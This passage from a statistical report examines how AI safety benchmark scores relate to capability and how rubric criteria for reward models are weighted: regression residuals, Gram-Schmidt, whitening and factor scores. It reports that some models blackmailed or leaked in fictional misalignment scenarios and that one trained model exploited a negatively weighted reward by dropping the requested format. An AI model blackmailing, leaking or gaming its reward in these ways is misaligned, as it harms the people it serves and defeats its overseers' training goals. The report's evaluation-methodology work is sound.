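Their measure of capability is the average of two standardized exam scores: MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. Ren and colleagues had analyzed GPQA as a safety benchmark because researchers use it to study how people could supervise models that know more than they do. GPQA correlated at 0.78 with Ren and colleagues' own capability score.

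Wang and colleagues asked whether the safety scores predicted three outcomes outside these benchmarks. The first was success on 40 customer-service tasks. The second was avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios designed to elicit misaligned behavior. The third was safety when a harmful request used a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get around a model's refusals.

They then computed the partial correlation between each safety score and each outcome from the models' ranks, holding capability fixed. A positive correlation means that models that are safer on the benchmark than their capability predicts also tend to have better outcomes than it predicts.

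| Predictor | Task success | Safety in misalignment scenarios | Safety under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, unadjusted | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge specificity, adjusted | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| R-Judge balanced accuracy, adjusted | +0.19 | +0.04 | −0.20 |
| InjecAgent, adjusted | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm, adjusted | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

More capable models completed more tasks and, in this group, were more likely to blackmail or leak. After capability was regressed out, none of the safety scores detectably predicted task success. The only clear relation left was between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test.

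These two tests both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. Their correlation is therefore good evidence that they measure the same thing, but much weaker evidence that either measures safety in general. AgentHarm's adjusted correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks was only 0.13.

AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model could score well because it is incompetent rather than cautious. Wang and colleagues checked this by replacing the AgentHarm score with a separate estimate of how often each model refused. The correlation with jailbreak safety fell only from 0.72 to 0.67. Models with high AgentHarm scores also did not seem to be refusing everything, because their scores had almost no relation to how often they answered harmless questions that sound dangerous. After the adjustment for capability, the remaining differences in AgentHarm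 scores therefore seem to reflect mostly a tendency to refuse harmful requests, which is a real but narrow safety property.

The sample is too small to say much about the weaker correlations. With 18 models, a true correlation has to be about 0.62 to have an 80% chance of being detected, and a true correlation of 0.4 would be missed about two times in three. For AgentHarm and task success, the plausible range runs from −0.79 to +0.23, so the failure to find a relation is not evidence that there is none. Even the correlation of 0.72 has a range from 0.17 to 0.97 when Wang and colleagues resample the developers. That correlation also excludes two models without valid AgentHarm results. If both had scored 0.90, the estimate would drop to 0.46 and its range would include zero.

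Correlations across a small group of models can be misleading. Earlier in the same project, R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety correlated at −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off between telling harmless actions from unsafe ones and refusing harmful tasks. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

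### When capability itself makes a model safer

Balanced accuracy on R-Judge correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, so regressing out MMLU would remove about half the variance in R-Judge scores. Much of the removed variance is probably valid signal. To see that an agent's action was unsafe, a model often has to know what a command does or why a file is sensitive, so a model that knows more will catch more unsafe actions. That makes the people relying on the model safer, whether the improvement came from safety training or from a larger model.

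A straight-line regression of balanced accuracy on GPQA, fitted to the published results for 18 of the models, predicts 0.81 for OpenAI's o3-mini, which scored 0.76. It predicts 0.60 for the much weaker Mistral-Nemo, which scored 0.63. Ranking by residual therefore puts Mistral-Nemo (+0.03) above o3-mini (−0.05). A company that used this ranking to choose between them for flagging dangerous actions would get the model that makes more mistakes.

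The residual can hide danger as well as safety. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and a model gets a higher safety score by knowing less. On biology, this score correlated at −0.88 with capability. After capability is regressed out, a small model that knows almost nothing about pathogens and a large one that knows a great deal would both have a residual of zero if each knew the amount typical of its capability, even though the large model could be far more dangerous.

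The same would happen with blackmail and leaks. If more capable models do these things more often, the adjusted score doesn't penalize a capable model for doing them as often as expected at its level of capability.

In other cases capability raises a safety score without making anyone safer. BBQ, a social bias benchmark, includes questions whose answers are stated in the text. These are included for comparison with the ambiguous questions, where stereotypes are more likely to affect the answer. Scores on the unambiguous questions correlated at 0.77 with capability, presumably because these questions mostly test reading comprehension, but some developers still report the scores as a safety result. Regressing out capability makes sense here, although dropping those questions from the safety score would be simpler.

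Whether to remove the overlap also depends on the decision the score informs. Ren and colleagues focus mainly on where safety researchers should put their effort. They argue that if a safety property improves as models grow, researchers may do more good by working on problems that growth will not solve. For that purpose, it makes sense to look at safety beyond what capability predicts. But someone deciding which model to deploy needs to know how safe each model is, including any safety that capability predicts.

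A developer who wants credit for a safety technique can do better than regression by applying the technique to one model and comparing the versions with and without it. Capability then stays roughly constant unless the technique changes it, which the developer can check with ordinary capability tests.

### When the capability measure misses some capability

Regression can also remove too little, because an exam that measures capability imperfectly leaves some of its influence in the residual.

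Westfall and Yarkoni illustrate this in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Both rise on hot days, and in one simulated sample of 120 days they correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. Ice cream sales seemed to predict swimming pool deaths beyond the effect of heat in 92% of 10,000 simulated samples.

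Safety scores could mislead an evaluator in the same way. Suppose two safety benchmarks measure nothing but capability and chance error, and each correlates with true capability at 0.9. They then correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The evaluator measures capability with an exam whose reliability is 0.8, so the exam correlates with true capability at √0.8, or 0.894, and with each benchmark at 0.9 × 0.894 = 0.805. The partial correlation of the two benchmarks with the exam held fixed is

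(0.81 − 0.805²) / (1 − 0.805²) = 0.162 / 0.352 = 0.46

True capability explains 81% of the variance in each benchmark, but the exam accounts for only 65%. The other 16% stays in both residuals and makes them correlate. An evaluator who sees this correlation after adjusting for capability might conclude that the two safety benchmarks share a safety property, but they share only the capability that the exam didn't measure.

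Testing more models would not help. With 18 models, a correlation of 0.46 would be statistically significant about half the time. With 80 it would nearly always be significant, and it would still be entirely spurious. A better exam does help:

| Reliability of the capability measure | Partial correlation of the two benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.18 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 0.80 | 0.46 |
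| 0.60 | 0.63 |

Reliability in this table means the share of the exam's variance that comes from the capability behind the safety scores. The usual checks can badly overestimate it. When Wang and colleagues compared random halves of the questions in the audit, MMLU and GPQA had reliabilities of 0.96 and 0.97. But both exams test static knowledge, and an agent's safety may also depend on planning and tool use. Their combined score correlated with success on the customer-service tasks at only 0.60. Noise in the task results, which came from a single run per model, must have lowered that correlation somewhat, but the exams probably also fail to measure much of what makes an agent capable.

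A hidden capability is unlikely to explain AgentHarm's correlation of 0.72 with jailbreak safety. The exam composite correlated with jailbreak safety at only 0.08, so the capability would have to affect both safety tests strongly yet barely affect MMLU or GPQA scores. A shared tendency to refuse harmful requests is a more natural explanation.

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which treat the covariate as an imperfect measure of something unobserved. If there is only one measure of capability, the evaluator has to assume a reliability and should try several values. With just two safety scores and a capability score, and a correction only for error in the latter, the calculation reduces to

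(R·r − pq) / √((R − p²)(R − q²))

where R is the assumed reliability, r is the correlation between the safety scores, and p and q are their correlations with measured capability. Setting R to 1 gives the ordinary partial correlation.

In the worked case, an assumed reliability of R = 0.8 correctly gives a correlation of zero. But R = 0.9 gives 0.32, and R = 0.75 gives −0.40, which looks like a trade-off between the two benchmarks. An error of 0.05 in R can therefore create a sizable correlation where there is none. An evaluator who reports the result for only one value of R hides most of the uncertainty.

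The correction also needs a lot of data. In simulations where the covariate had a strong influence, Westfall and Yarkoni needed about 80 observations to detect a true partial correlation of 0.3 if the covariate was measured without error. They needed about 180 if its reliability was 0.8, and about 1,200 if its reliability was 0.4. In an audit of AI systems, each observation is a model, and Wang and colleagues had at most 22 models in their main analysis.

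### How the residual depends on the other models

Unlike its raw safety score, a model's residual can change when other models are added to or removed from the sample, because the regression line depends on all of them. In the regression of R-Judge's balanced accuracy on GPQA, Mistral-Nemo's residual was +0.03, slightly better than expected for its capability. Leaving out Meta's three Llama models changes it to −0.01, slightly worse than expected.

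R-Judge specificity correlated with MMLU at 0.85 across the first nine models that Wang and colleagues tested, but at 0.16 across a later group of 20. Regressing out MMLU would have removed 72% of the variance in specificity in the first group and 3% in the second. An evaluator who tested only the first nine models would have concluded that the score mostly measured capability.

Wang and colleagues also expanded the sample for the misalignment scenarios from 21 models to 40, and the correlation between capability and safety went from −0.44 to −0.16. Among the 19 new models alone, it was +0.07. These estimates are uncertain enough that the underlying relation may not have changed, but the adjustment would still change. A model one standard deviation above average in capability would get a bonus of 0.44 standard deviations based on the first sample and 0.16 based on the expanded one.

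Ren and colleagues analyzed base models, which have not been trained as assistants, separately from chat models. For harmful requests without a jailbreak, the correlation between safety and capability was −0.66 among base models and −0.18 among chat models. For BBQ's ambiguous questions, it was +0.31 among base models and −0.37 among chat models, so regressing out capability within each group would lower the scores of capable base models and raise those of capable chat models.

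The relationship between capability and safety may also differ by developer. Among companies with at least four models in the expanded sample, the rank correlation between capability and safety in the misalignment scenarios was positive for Anthropic (0.71) and OpenAI (0.59) but negative for Google (−0.60), Qwen (−0.90) and Mistral (−1.00). These figures are very rough because each company had only four to eight models. But if the differences are real, a single line through all the models describes none of these companies well. Models of similar capability also behaved very differently. o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 had similar exam composites, but o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of its decisions and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%.

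The result also depends on what counts as one observation. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages and treated each of the 100 combinations as an observation. MMLU accuracy correlated at −0.47 with attack success rate and at +0.84 with cultural sensitivity. The correlations shrank to −0.03 and +0.23 after subtracting the average for each model and each language.

Part of the original relation could therefore reflect differences between languages. The models scored about as well on MMLU in Spanish as in English (87.7% against 89.2%), yet attacks succeeded 48% of the time in Spanish and 35% in English. But subtracting each model's average also removes any safety that a more capable model gains in every language, so the near-zero correlation does not show that capability has no effect on attack success.

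If an evaluator refits the line whenever a competitor releases a model, a model's published residual can change. Fitting the line once to a fixed set of models prevents this. AlpacaEval similarly estimates the difficulty of its instructions only once. But new models soon become more capable than any in the fixed set, and the line then extrapolates their expected safety from weaker models.

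## Why does the order matter in Gram-Schmidt orthogonalization?

When an evaluator regresses out length or capability, the direction of the regression is clear because the covariate is not part of the composite. With two overlapping criteria, the evaluator can regress honesty on helpfulness or helpfulness on honesty, and the resulting composites can rank the same systems differently. Gram-Schmidt orthogonalization extends this choice to any number of criteria. The evaluator puts them in an order, and the procedure residualizes each criterion on the ones before it.

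### The procedure

The method carries the names of the Danish actuary Jørgen Pedersen Gram, who published it in 1883, and Erhard Schmidt, although Laplace knew of it earlier. For standardized ratings of helpfulness (A), honesty (B) and harmlessness (C), it has these steps:

1. Keep A as it is.
2. Regress B on A and keep the residual.
3. Regress C on both A and B and keep the residual.
4. Optionally, divide each residual by its standard deviation, so that every score has variance 1.

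The evaluator would regress a fourth criterion on all three of these, and so on. None of the new scores correlates with any other.

The order determines which criterion is credited with shared variance. In the running example, A and B correlate at 0.8, C correlates with neither, and A + B + C has a variance of 4.6. If A goes first, it explains (1 + 0.8)² = 3.24 of that, or 70%, because it is credited with the variance it shares with B. B's residual, the part of B that A doesn't predict, adds 0.36, or 8%, and C adds the remaining 22%. If B goes first, B explains 70% and A's residual adds 8%.

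Software often does all this in one step, using a matrix factorization called the Cholesky decomposition. Bauer, Scharfe and Truong (2026), in *Orthogonalization Methods in Pair Natural Orbital Optimization*, a chemistry tutorial, describe Cholesky orthogonalization as the matrix equivalent of Gram-Schmidt. But Cholesky methods differ in which score they leave intact. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, factor the covariance matrix of the scores, which leaves the first score intact. *Optimal whitening and decorrelation* (2015) factors the inverse of that matrix, which leaves the last score intact with the usual lower triangular factor. An evaluator who switches between these implementations could reverse the order without noticing.

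### Adding the new scores only changes the weights

For two criteria with correlation r, the sum of the scores without rescaling is

A + (B − rA) = (1 − r)A + B

This is the original composite with less weight on A. With any number of criteria, adding up the new scores still gives a weighted sum of the original ratings, because each new score is one original rating minus multiples of earlier ones. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about reinforcement learning, where decorrelating several rewards and adding them up amounts to putting different weights on the raw rewards.

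An evaluator could therefore skip the regressions, enter the final weights directly, and get exactly the same composite. Within a composite, changing the weights can remove any halo that orthogonalizing can. Orthogonalizing is an awkward way to choose weights, since the evaluator usually never sees them.

Suppose A and B correlate at 0.5 and A goes first. With rescaling, the composite is

A + (B − 0.5A) / √0.75 = 0.42A + 1.15B

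| Composite | Weight on A | Weight on B | Correlation with A | Correlation with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| A first, not rescaled | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| A first, rescaled | 0.42 | 1.15 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

So B dominates the composite, even though A went first and was assigned the variance they share. The composite adds two uncorrelated scores, A itself and the rescaled residual of B. B correlates with both, at 0.5 with A and 0.87 with its own residual, while A correlates only with itself. An evaluator who puts the most important criterion first, as seems natural, therefore gives it the smaller weight.

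The order can also determine which system ranks higher. Suppose one system scores 1 on helpfulness and 0.2 on honesty, and another scores 0.2 and 1. The plain sum is 1.2 for both. With helpfulness first, the rescaled composite is 0.65 for the helpful system and 1.24 for the honest one. With honesty first, the two scores are reversed. If a developer reports only that the criteria "were orthogonalized", readers can't tell which order produced the ranking.

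### When a better rating lowers the composite

At higher correlations the weight on A can fall below zero. In the running example, with A first and every score rescaled, the composite is

A + (B − 0.8A) / 0.6 + C = −0.33A + 1.67B + C

If a developer makes an answer one standard deviation more helpful without changing its honesty or harmlessness, its composite score drops by 0.33.

A model trained on the composite can raise its score by becoming less helpful at a given level of honesty, and training tends to produce this kind of change. The problem is easy to miss because the composite still correlates with helpfulness at 0.58. More helpful answers tend to be more honest, and the large weight on honesty more than offsets the penalty on helpfulness.

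The composite still fixes double counting when the helpfulness and honesty ratings agree. In the example from the start of the report, the response rated (1, 1, −1) ranked higher under the plain sum than the one rated (0, 0, 0.9), despite being below average on harmlessness. The orthogonalized composite scores them 0.33 and 0.9 in either order, because the weights on helpfulness and honesty add up to 1.33 instead of 2. The order changes the score only when an answer's helpfulness and honesty ratings differ, but such answers are also the reason to score the two separately.

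For two overlapping criteria, the weight on A is 1 − r / √(1 − r²), which is negative when r is above about 0.71 (r² > 1/2). Giving A's score twice the nominal weight of the others raises this threshold to 0.89. Without rescaling, the weight is 1 − r, which is never negative.

That last reassurance applies only to two overlapping criteria. If more of them overlap, the procedure subtracts a multiple of A from each one that follows, and the subtractions add up. When all the criteria correlate equally with each other, these are the correlations above which the first one gets a negative weight:

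| Number of overlapping criteria | Without rescaling | With rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | never | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.32 |

The consulting benchmark described earlier has five reasoning criteria with correlations between 0.45 and 0.74. Even if every correlation were 0.45, the first criterion would have a weight of −0.19 without rescaling and −0.39 with it. A negative weight is therefore close to the normal result for typical AI rubrics.

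Olaleye and colleagues observed the effect of a negative weight when they trained a small language model on math problems. They used one reward for a correct answer and a lower-weighted one for a correct answer in the requested format. The two rewards correlated at about 0.98 early on. The researchers decorrelated them with a symmetric method, which has no order but gave the format reward a negative weight. The average format reward then fell from 0.67 to 0.13 over the run while accuracy kept rising, because the model learned to give correct answers in the wrong format. In a comparison run without decorrelation, both rose.

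Gram-Schmidt would still have given one criterion a negative weight, and the order determines which one. With the same correlation and nominal weights (1 for accuracy and 0.3 for format), placing accuracy first gives weights of −0.48 on accuracy and 1.51 on format. Placing format first makes the format weight strongly negative.

But a negative weight doesn't always ruin a run. In Olaleye and colleagues' experiments on calling software tools, the average weights on some minor rewards were also slightly negative, but nothing collapsed. They think it mattered whether the model could easily lower the penalized reward.

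### Sequential designs in recent reward training

Xia and colleagues choose the order deliberately. A judge scores each answer on rubric items grouped into five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, reasoning helpfulness, communication style and safety. A separate reward model gives each answer a general preference score. They worry that this score largely repeats the rubric, so they place it last and residualize it on the rubric dimensions that apply to the prompt. The remainder should reflect qualities that the rubric misses. They then rescale everything and add the results with equal weights.

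They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, with each version of the reward and tested it on version 2.0 of Arena-Hard. These are average scores over the last third of training:

| Training reward | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Rubric alone | 67.41 |
| Preference score alone | 77.08 |
| Rubric dimensions and preference score, not orthogonalized | 78.13 |
| Rubric dimensions and preference score, orthogonalized | 79.58 |

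Orthogonalizing added 1.45 points, which Xia and colleagues attribute to removing the part of the preference score that the rubric already explains. Another possible explanation is that rescaling put more weight on the preference score, which came last. The last criterion in a rescaled sequence always has at least its original weight, and usually more. If the rubric dimensions explained half the variance in the preference scores, the weight on those scores would be 1 / √0.5, or 1.41, while the weights on the overlapping rubric dimensions would generally shrink. The preference score was by far the better reward on its own, so giving it more weight might have helped without any orthogonalizing.

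A run using a plain weighted sum that favors the preference score would test this, and so would a run that places that score first, but Xia and colleagues report neither. They also do not explain the order of the five rubric dimensions, and that order affects the weights just as much.

They use the same procedure to diagnose a problem in training. As the total rubric reward rose, the orthogonalized scores for factual reliability and communication style fell. By their formula, only the last orthogonalized dimension contains just the information unique to it, although they describe every dimension that way. If they followed the order in which they list the dimensions, communication style came fourth, so its score is the part that instruction following, factual reliability and reasoning helpfulness do not predict. A different order could have shown a different trend. Their better evidence is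 the raw scores, before any orthogonalization, on the rubric items about conciseness, which also declined steadily.

*Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) has a more cautious design. The reward for the final outcome comes first and stays intact. A checklist then produces another reward, and the model receives a bonus only for the part that exceeds what the outcome reward would suggest:

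bonus = λ · max(0, checklist − α · outcome)

Here α is a running average of the ratio between the two rewards, and λ sets the size of the bonus. This is not quite Gram-Schmidt, because α is not a regression slope and the bonus can still correlate with the outcome reward. The method also doesn't divide by a standard deviation, which would inflate the bonus if it were small. If the developer adds the bonus to the outcome reward, the outcome's weight is 1 − λα whenever the bonus is positive. This weight stays positive as long as λα is below 1, which the developer can check in advance.

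### Can an evaluator justify one order?

A set of n criteria can be ordered in n factorial ways, which is 6 for three criteria, 120 for five, and more than 3.6 million for ten. In the running example, the six orders produce only two different composites because harmlessness doesn't overlap with the other two criteria. When all the criteria overlap, every order can produce a different composite.

Statisticians met this problem when they tried to divide a regression's explained variance among correlated predictors. William Kruskal considered it relatively acceptable to credit the predictors one after another if they have a relevant, known order, but he wrote that the approach fails without one.

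The data cannot determine the order. Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, describes two causal models that imply the same regression. A variable affects the outcome entirely through two other predictors in the first model and has no effect on it in the second. Its regression coefficient is zero in both, but it deserves credit only in the first. Grömping points out that researchers who let an automatic selection procedure choose the order can end up with quite arbitrary shares of credit.

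An evaluator may know from other sources how the criteria are causally related. If honesty is part of what makes an answer helpful, as in the earlier drug dose example, there is a case for placing honesty first so that it gets credit for the overlap. The evaluator still has to choose the weights. With a correlation of 0.8 and a rescaled residual, weighting honesty and the helpfulness residual equally gives the original honesty rating a weight of −0.33. To weight the two original ratings equally, the evaluator would have to give honesty three times the weight of the helpfulness residual.

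### Averaging over all the orders

For cases without a known order, Kruskal mainly suggested computing each predictor's share in every order and averaging the results. Grömping traces this idea to a 1980 book by Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, and lists several researchers who later reinvented it. This average equals the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a team produces. Each member's share is the average of what they add over all the orders in which the members could join.

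For the plain sum A + B + C in the running example, the averages are reasonable:

| Order | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness before honesty | 70% | 8% | 22% |
| Honesty before helpfulness | 8% | 70% | 22% |
| Average | 39% | 39% | 22% |

The calculation is manageable for most rubrics, because a criterion's added share depends on which criteria come before it, not on their order. Ten criteria have 3.6 million orders but only 1,024 subsets. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) applies the same approach outside regression, to banks' stress tests and credit-loss forecasts, where the effect of changing one input depends on which others have already changed.

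Giving every order equal weight is itself an assumption. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) quotes Shapley's description of his value as an assessment based on "ignorance or disregard of the social organization of the players". An evaluator who has good evidence that honesty causes helpfulness would ignore that evidence by averaging equally over all orders.

Shapley shares also do not show whether a criterion raises or lowers the composite. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, recommend Shapley shares for correlated variables partly because the shares are never negative. But the paper shows that a variable the formula does not use can have a positive share. If a composite consisted of helpfulness alone, and honesty correlated with helpfulness at 0.8, honesty would receive 0.8² / 2, or 32% of the variance.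 In the orthogonalized composite −0.33A + 1.67B + C, helpfulness has a share of 17%, although raising it lowers the score. Grömping defends giving credit to unused variables as a precaution when the causal structure is unknown. But an evaluator auditing a composite also needs to look at the weights.

Another option is to average the composites over all orders. In the running example this gives 0.67A + 0.67B + C, which reduces the double counting and treats helpfulness and honesty alike. An evaluator could have chosen these weights without running any regressions. When every criterion correlates equally with every other, the average has equal weights, so the correction leaves the plain sum's ranking of systems unchanged.

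Averaging over orders can also produce negative weights. Suppose A correlates at 0.65 with both B and C, which do not correlate with each other. With rescaling, the weight on A ranges from −2.03 to 2.54 depending on the order, and averages −0.11 across all orders.

### Avoiding the order altogether

Symmetric orthogonalization adjusts all the criteria at once, so there is no order to choose. Chemists call it Löwdin orthogonalization, and Aiken, Erdos and colleagues (1980), in *On Löwdin orthogonalization*, proved that it keeps the vectors closer to the originals, in the least-squares sense, than any other orthogonalization does. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) whitens rewards this way before adding them. Olaleye and colleagues also chose the symmetric method, noting that the Cholesky version depends on the order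 the developer lists the rewards in. Their math experiment shows that the symmetric method can still reverse a reward when the nominal weights are unequal.

*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) leaves the criteria unchanged and estimates their weights directly, partly because equal weights count a property more than once when several criteria describe it. Gram-Schmidt is supposed to solve the same problem. Since the sum of orthogonalized criteria is a weighted sum of the originals, estimating the weights directly loses nothing that orthogonalizing could provide. It also lets the evaluator see each weight and notice if any are negative.

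## Do whitening and factor scores give better weights?

An evaluator can also compute weights from the correlations among the criteria, without having to put them in order. Whitening and inverse-covariance weights reduce the influence of positively correlated criteria, while principal components and factor scores increase it.

### Opposite weights from the same correlations

In the running example, each criterion's correlations, including its correlation of 1 with itself, add up to 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 for helpfulness (A) and honesty (B), and 1 for harmlessness (C). With C's weight set to 1, whitening gives A and B a weight of 1/√1.8, or 0.75, each. Inverse-covariance weighting gives them 1/1.8, or 0.56, each.

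When the correlations are less regular, the calculation needs the whole covariance matrix Σ, which lists each criterion's variance and its covariance with every other criterion. Whitening the criteria and summing the results gives the weights Σ^(−1/2)·1, where 1 is a column of ones. Inverse-covariance weights are Σ^(−1)·1.

The first principal component maximizes the composite's variance. A and B are positively correlated, so any weight on C (harmlessness) would lower that variance, and C gets a weight of zero.

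| Method | Weight on A and on B | Weight on C | Share of the composite's variance from A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-covariance | 0.56 | 1 | 53% |
| Whitening | 0.75 | 1 | 67% |
| Plain sum | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| First principal component | 1 | 0 | 100% |

Whitening returns the pair's share to 67%, the share it would have if all three criteria were unrelated. Inverse-covariance weights go further and make every criterion correlate equally with the composite (0.69 here). They come close to a 50–50 split between the pair and harmlessness.

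The choice of method can reverse a ranking. The response rated (1, 1, −1) at the start of the report ranks above the one rated (0, 0, 0.9) under the plain sum and the first component, but below it under the other two methods.

Adding a criterion can also change the first component completely. Suppose the evaluator adds a toxicity rating, scored so that higher is better, that correlates at 0.85 with harmlessness and not at all with helpfulness or honesty. Harmlessness and toxicity are now more closely correlated than helpfulness and honesty, so they get all the weight, and the weights on helpfulness and honesty drop to zero.

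Whitened and inverse-covariance weights have a different weakness. Like Gram-Schmidt weights, they can be negative. Suppose A correlates equally with B and C, which are uncorrelated with each other. The inverse-covariance weight on A is negative when A's correlation with each is above 0.5, and the whitened weight is negative when it is above two thirds.

### The best weights depend on the target

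The table below uses the same correlations throughout and changes only the target, which is what the evaluator wants to measure. As before, G is the part that A and B share. Each figure is a composite's correlation with the target.

| Target | Inverse-covariance | Whitening | Plain sum | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G alone, with C as noise | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| G and harmlessness equally | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
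| All three rated qualities equally, with no error in the ratings | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| The separate parts of A and B, plus C, with G as halo | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.27 |

If A and B are two noisy readings of the only thing that matters, their agreement is the best evidence available, and whitening discards some of it. If harmlessness matters as much as G, the first component is by far the worst choice. The correlation matrix is identical in all four rows, so an evaluator can't use it to determine which row applies.

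In the last row, whitening raises the correlation only from 0.51 to 0.56, and even the best possible weights reach only 0.64. Reweighting can't remove the halo alone, because lowering the weights on A and B also reduces the contribution of their separate qualities.

A first component is suitable when the goal is to measure what the tests have in common, as it was for the capability score that Ren and colleagues built from 12 benchmarks. A composite that includes safety usually has a different purpose. Its designer included harmlessness because the other criteria did not cover it, and a first component gives harmlessness little weight for the same reason.

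### How factor scores work

The simplest form of factor analysis models each standardized rating as one unobserved factor multiplied by the rating's loading, λ, plus an error specific to that rating. The error has variance 1 − λ². If the errors are independent, the correlation between two ratings is the product of their loadings.

Suppose three ratings correlate at 0.63, 0.45 and 0.35. The first rating's squared loading is then 0.63 × 0.45 / 0.35 = 0.81, so its loading is 0.9, and the other two are 0.7 and 0.5. The factor score weights each rating in proportion to

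λ / (1 − λ²)

These weights are in the ratio 7.1 to 2.1 to 1, so the rating that agrees most with the others counts about seven times as much as the one that agrees least. This makes sense if the factor is quality, but if it is a judge's overall impression, the formula gives the most weight to the rating with the most halo.

Factor scores are not unique, for several reasons. One is that two correlated ratings are not enough to determine the loadings. A correlation of 0.8 fits loadings of 0.89 and 0.89, but it also fits 0.95 and 0.84, which would give helpfulness 3.4 times the weight of honesty. To choose between them, an analyst has to assume something extra, such as equal loadings.

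Factor scores can also be calculated with more than one formula. The regression method minimizes the average squared error but pulls scores towards the mean, while the Bartlett method avoids that pull but has a larger average squared error. In the running example with equal loadings, an answer rated 1 on both helpfulness and honesty gets 0.99 by regression and 1.12 by Bartlett. The two methods always produce the same ranking when there is one factor, but their rankings can differ when there are several correlated factors.

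Finally, the ratings do not uniquely determine the factor. The part of the true factor that the factor score does not capture is uncorrelated with every rating, so reversing its sign gives another factor that fits the ratings equally well. If the factor score and the true factor correlate at ρ, the true factor and this alternative correlate at 2ρ² − 1. In the running example ρ is 0.94, so they correlate at 0.78. If ρ were 0.8, they would correlate at only 0.28. An estimated score can therefore rank systems consistently while leaving a lot of doubt about what the factor is.

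### The dispute over sum scores

Psychologists disagree about whether factor scores are worth the extra work. In *Thinking twice about sum scores* (2020), McNeish and Wolf argue that summing items corresponds to a factor model in which every item has the same loading and the same error variance. They want researchers to test those assumptions before adding items up.

They illustrated this with six cognitive test scores from 301 students. Factor scores from the equal-loading model correlated perfectly with the plain sum. When they let the loadings differ, the values ranged from .17 to .85, and the new factor scores correlated with the sum at only .87. Of two students who each had a sum of 28, one now scored 0.88 standard deviations below average and the other 1.43 above.

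The problem here may be the single factor rather than the sum. Three of the tests measure verbal skill and three measure speed, and the one-factor model fitted the data poorly even with free loadings. The factor mostly reflected the verbal tests. The student it placed below average had scored 5, 10 and 7 on the speed tests, while the student it placed above average had scored 3, 5 and 5. Speed had nearly dropped out of the score, much as harmlessness drops out of the first component.

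McNeish and Wolf then fitted separate verbal and speed factors, which described the data much better. Within each group, the plain sum and the factor score were nearly interchangeable, with a squared correlation of .99 for the verbal tests and .96 for the speed tests.

Critics replied that using a sum does not mean assuming equal loadings. They considered a plain sum of items meant to measure one thing reasonable if a single factor describes the items adequately, even with unequal loadings. Unequal loadings only change how to calculate the sum's reliability. The critics also estimated factor-score weights for a 14-item neuroticism scale from 200 people and applied them to 3,800 others, repeating this 100 times. The factor scores predicted ten outcomes, such as health and education, about as well as plain sums did. The largest difference was between correlations of .25 and .24.

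McNeish and Wolf argue that small differences between scoring methods can still change a conclusion. When they compared the students' two schools on speed, the difference was significant using sums (p = .02) but not using factor scores (p = .07). The estimated differences were nearly the same, at 0.28 and 0.26 standard deviations, but the conclusion changed because the p-values fell on opposite sides of .05.

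The example suggests that, in a composite, the exact weights within a group of criteria that reflect the same quality make little difference, but the weights between groups can matter a lot. Factor loadings do not measure how much verbal skill should count relative to speed, or helpfulness relative to harmlessness.

### Whitened weights for rubrics

Shen and colleagues use whitening to weight rubrics that a language model writes for each prompt. They start from a limit on how often the judge will prefer the wrong response.

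For each pair of responses, let Y be +1 if the first is truly better and −1 if the second is. Each rubric item gives its own verdict, which on average equals μ times Y. The number μ is the item's edge over guessing, and whatever the edge does not explain is error. If w is the column of weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the errors, then

probability of a wrong verdict ≤ exp( −(w·μ)² / (2·wᵀΣw) )

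The numerator, (w·μ)², grows with the items' combined edge, and wᵀΣw is the variance of their combined error. If (w·μ)² is four times that variance, the judge is wrong at most 13.5% of the time. The formula assumes that every item has a positive edge and that the errors rarely take extreme values.

Correlated errors limit how much adding items helps. If m equally good items have errors that all correlate at ρ, together they are as informative as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent items. At ρ = 0.25, 20 items are as informative as about 3.5 independent ones, and adding more items can never raise that number above four.

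The weights that minimize the bound are Σ^(−1)·μ, but an evaluator can't estimate μ without labels showing which response is better. Shen and colleagues therefore use Σ^(−1/2)·1, which they call whitened uniform weights. They show that these weights give the best worst-case result if the edges in whitened coordinates are all nonnegative and there is no reason to expect any one to be larger than another.

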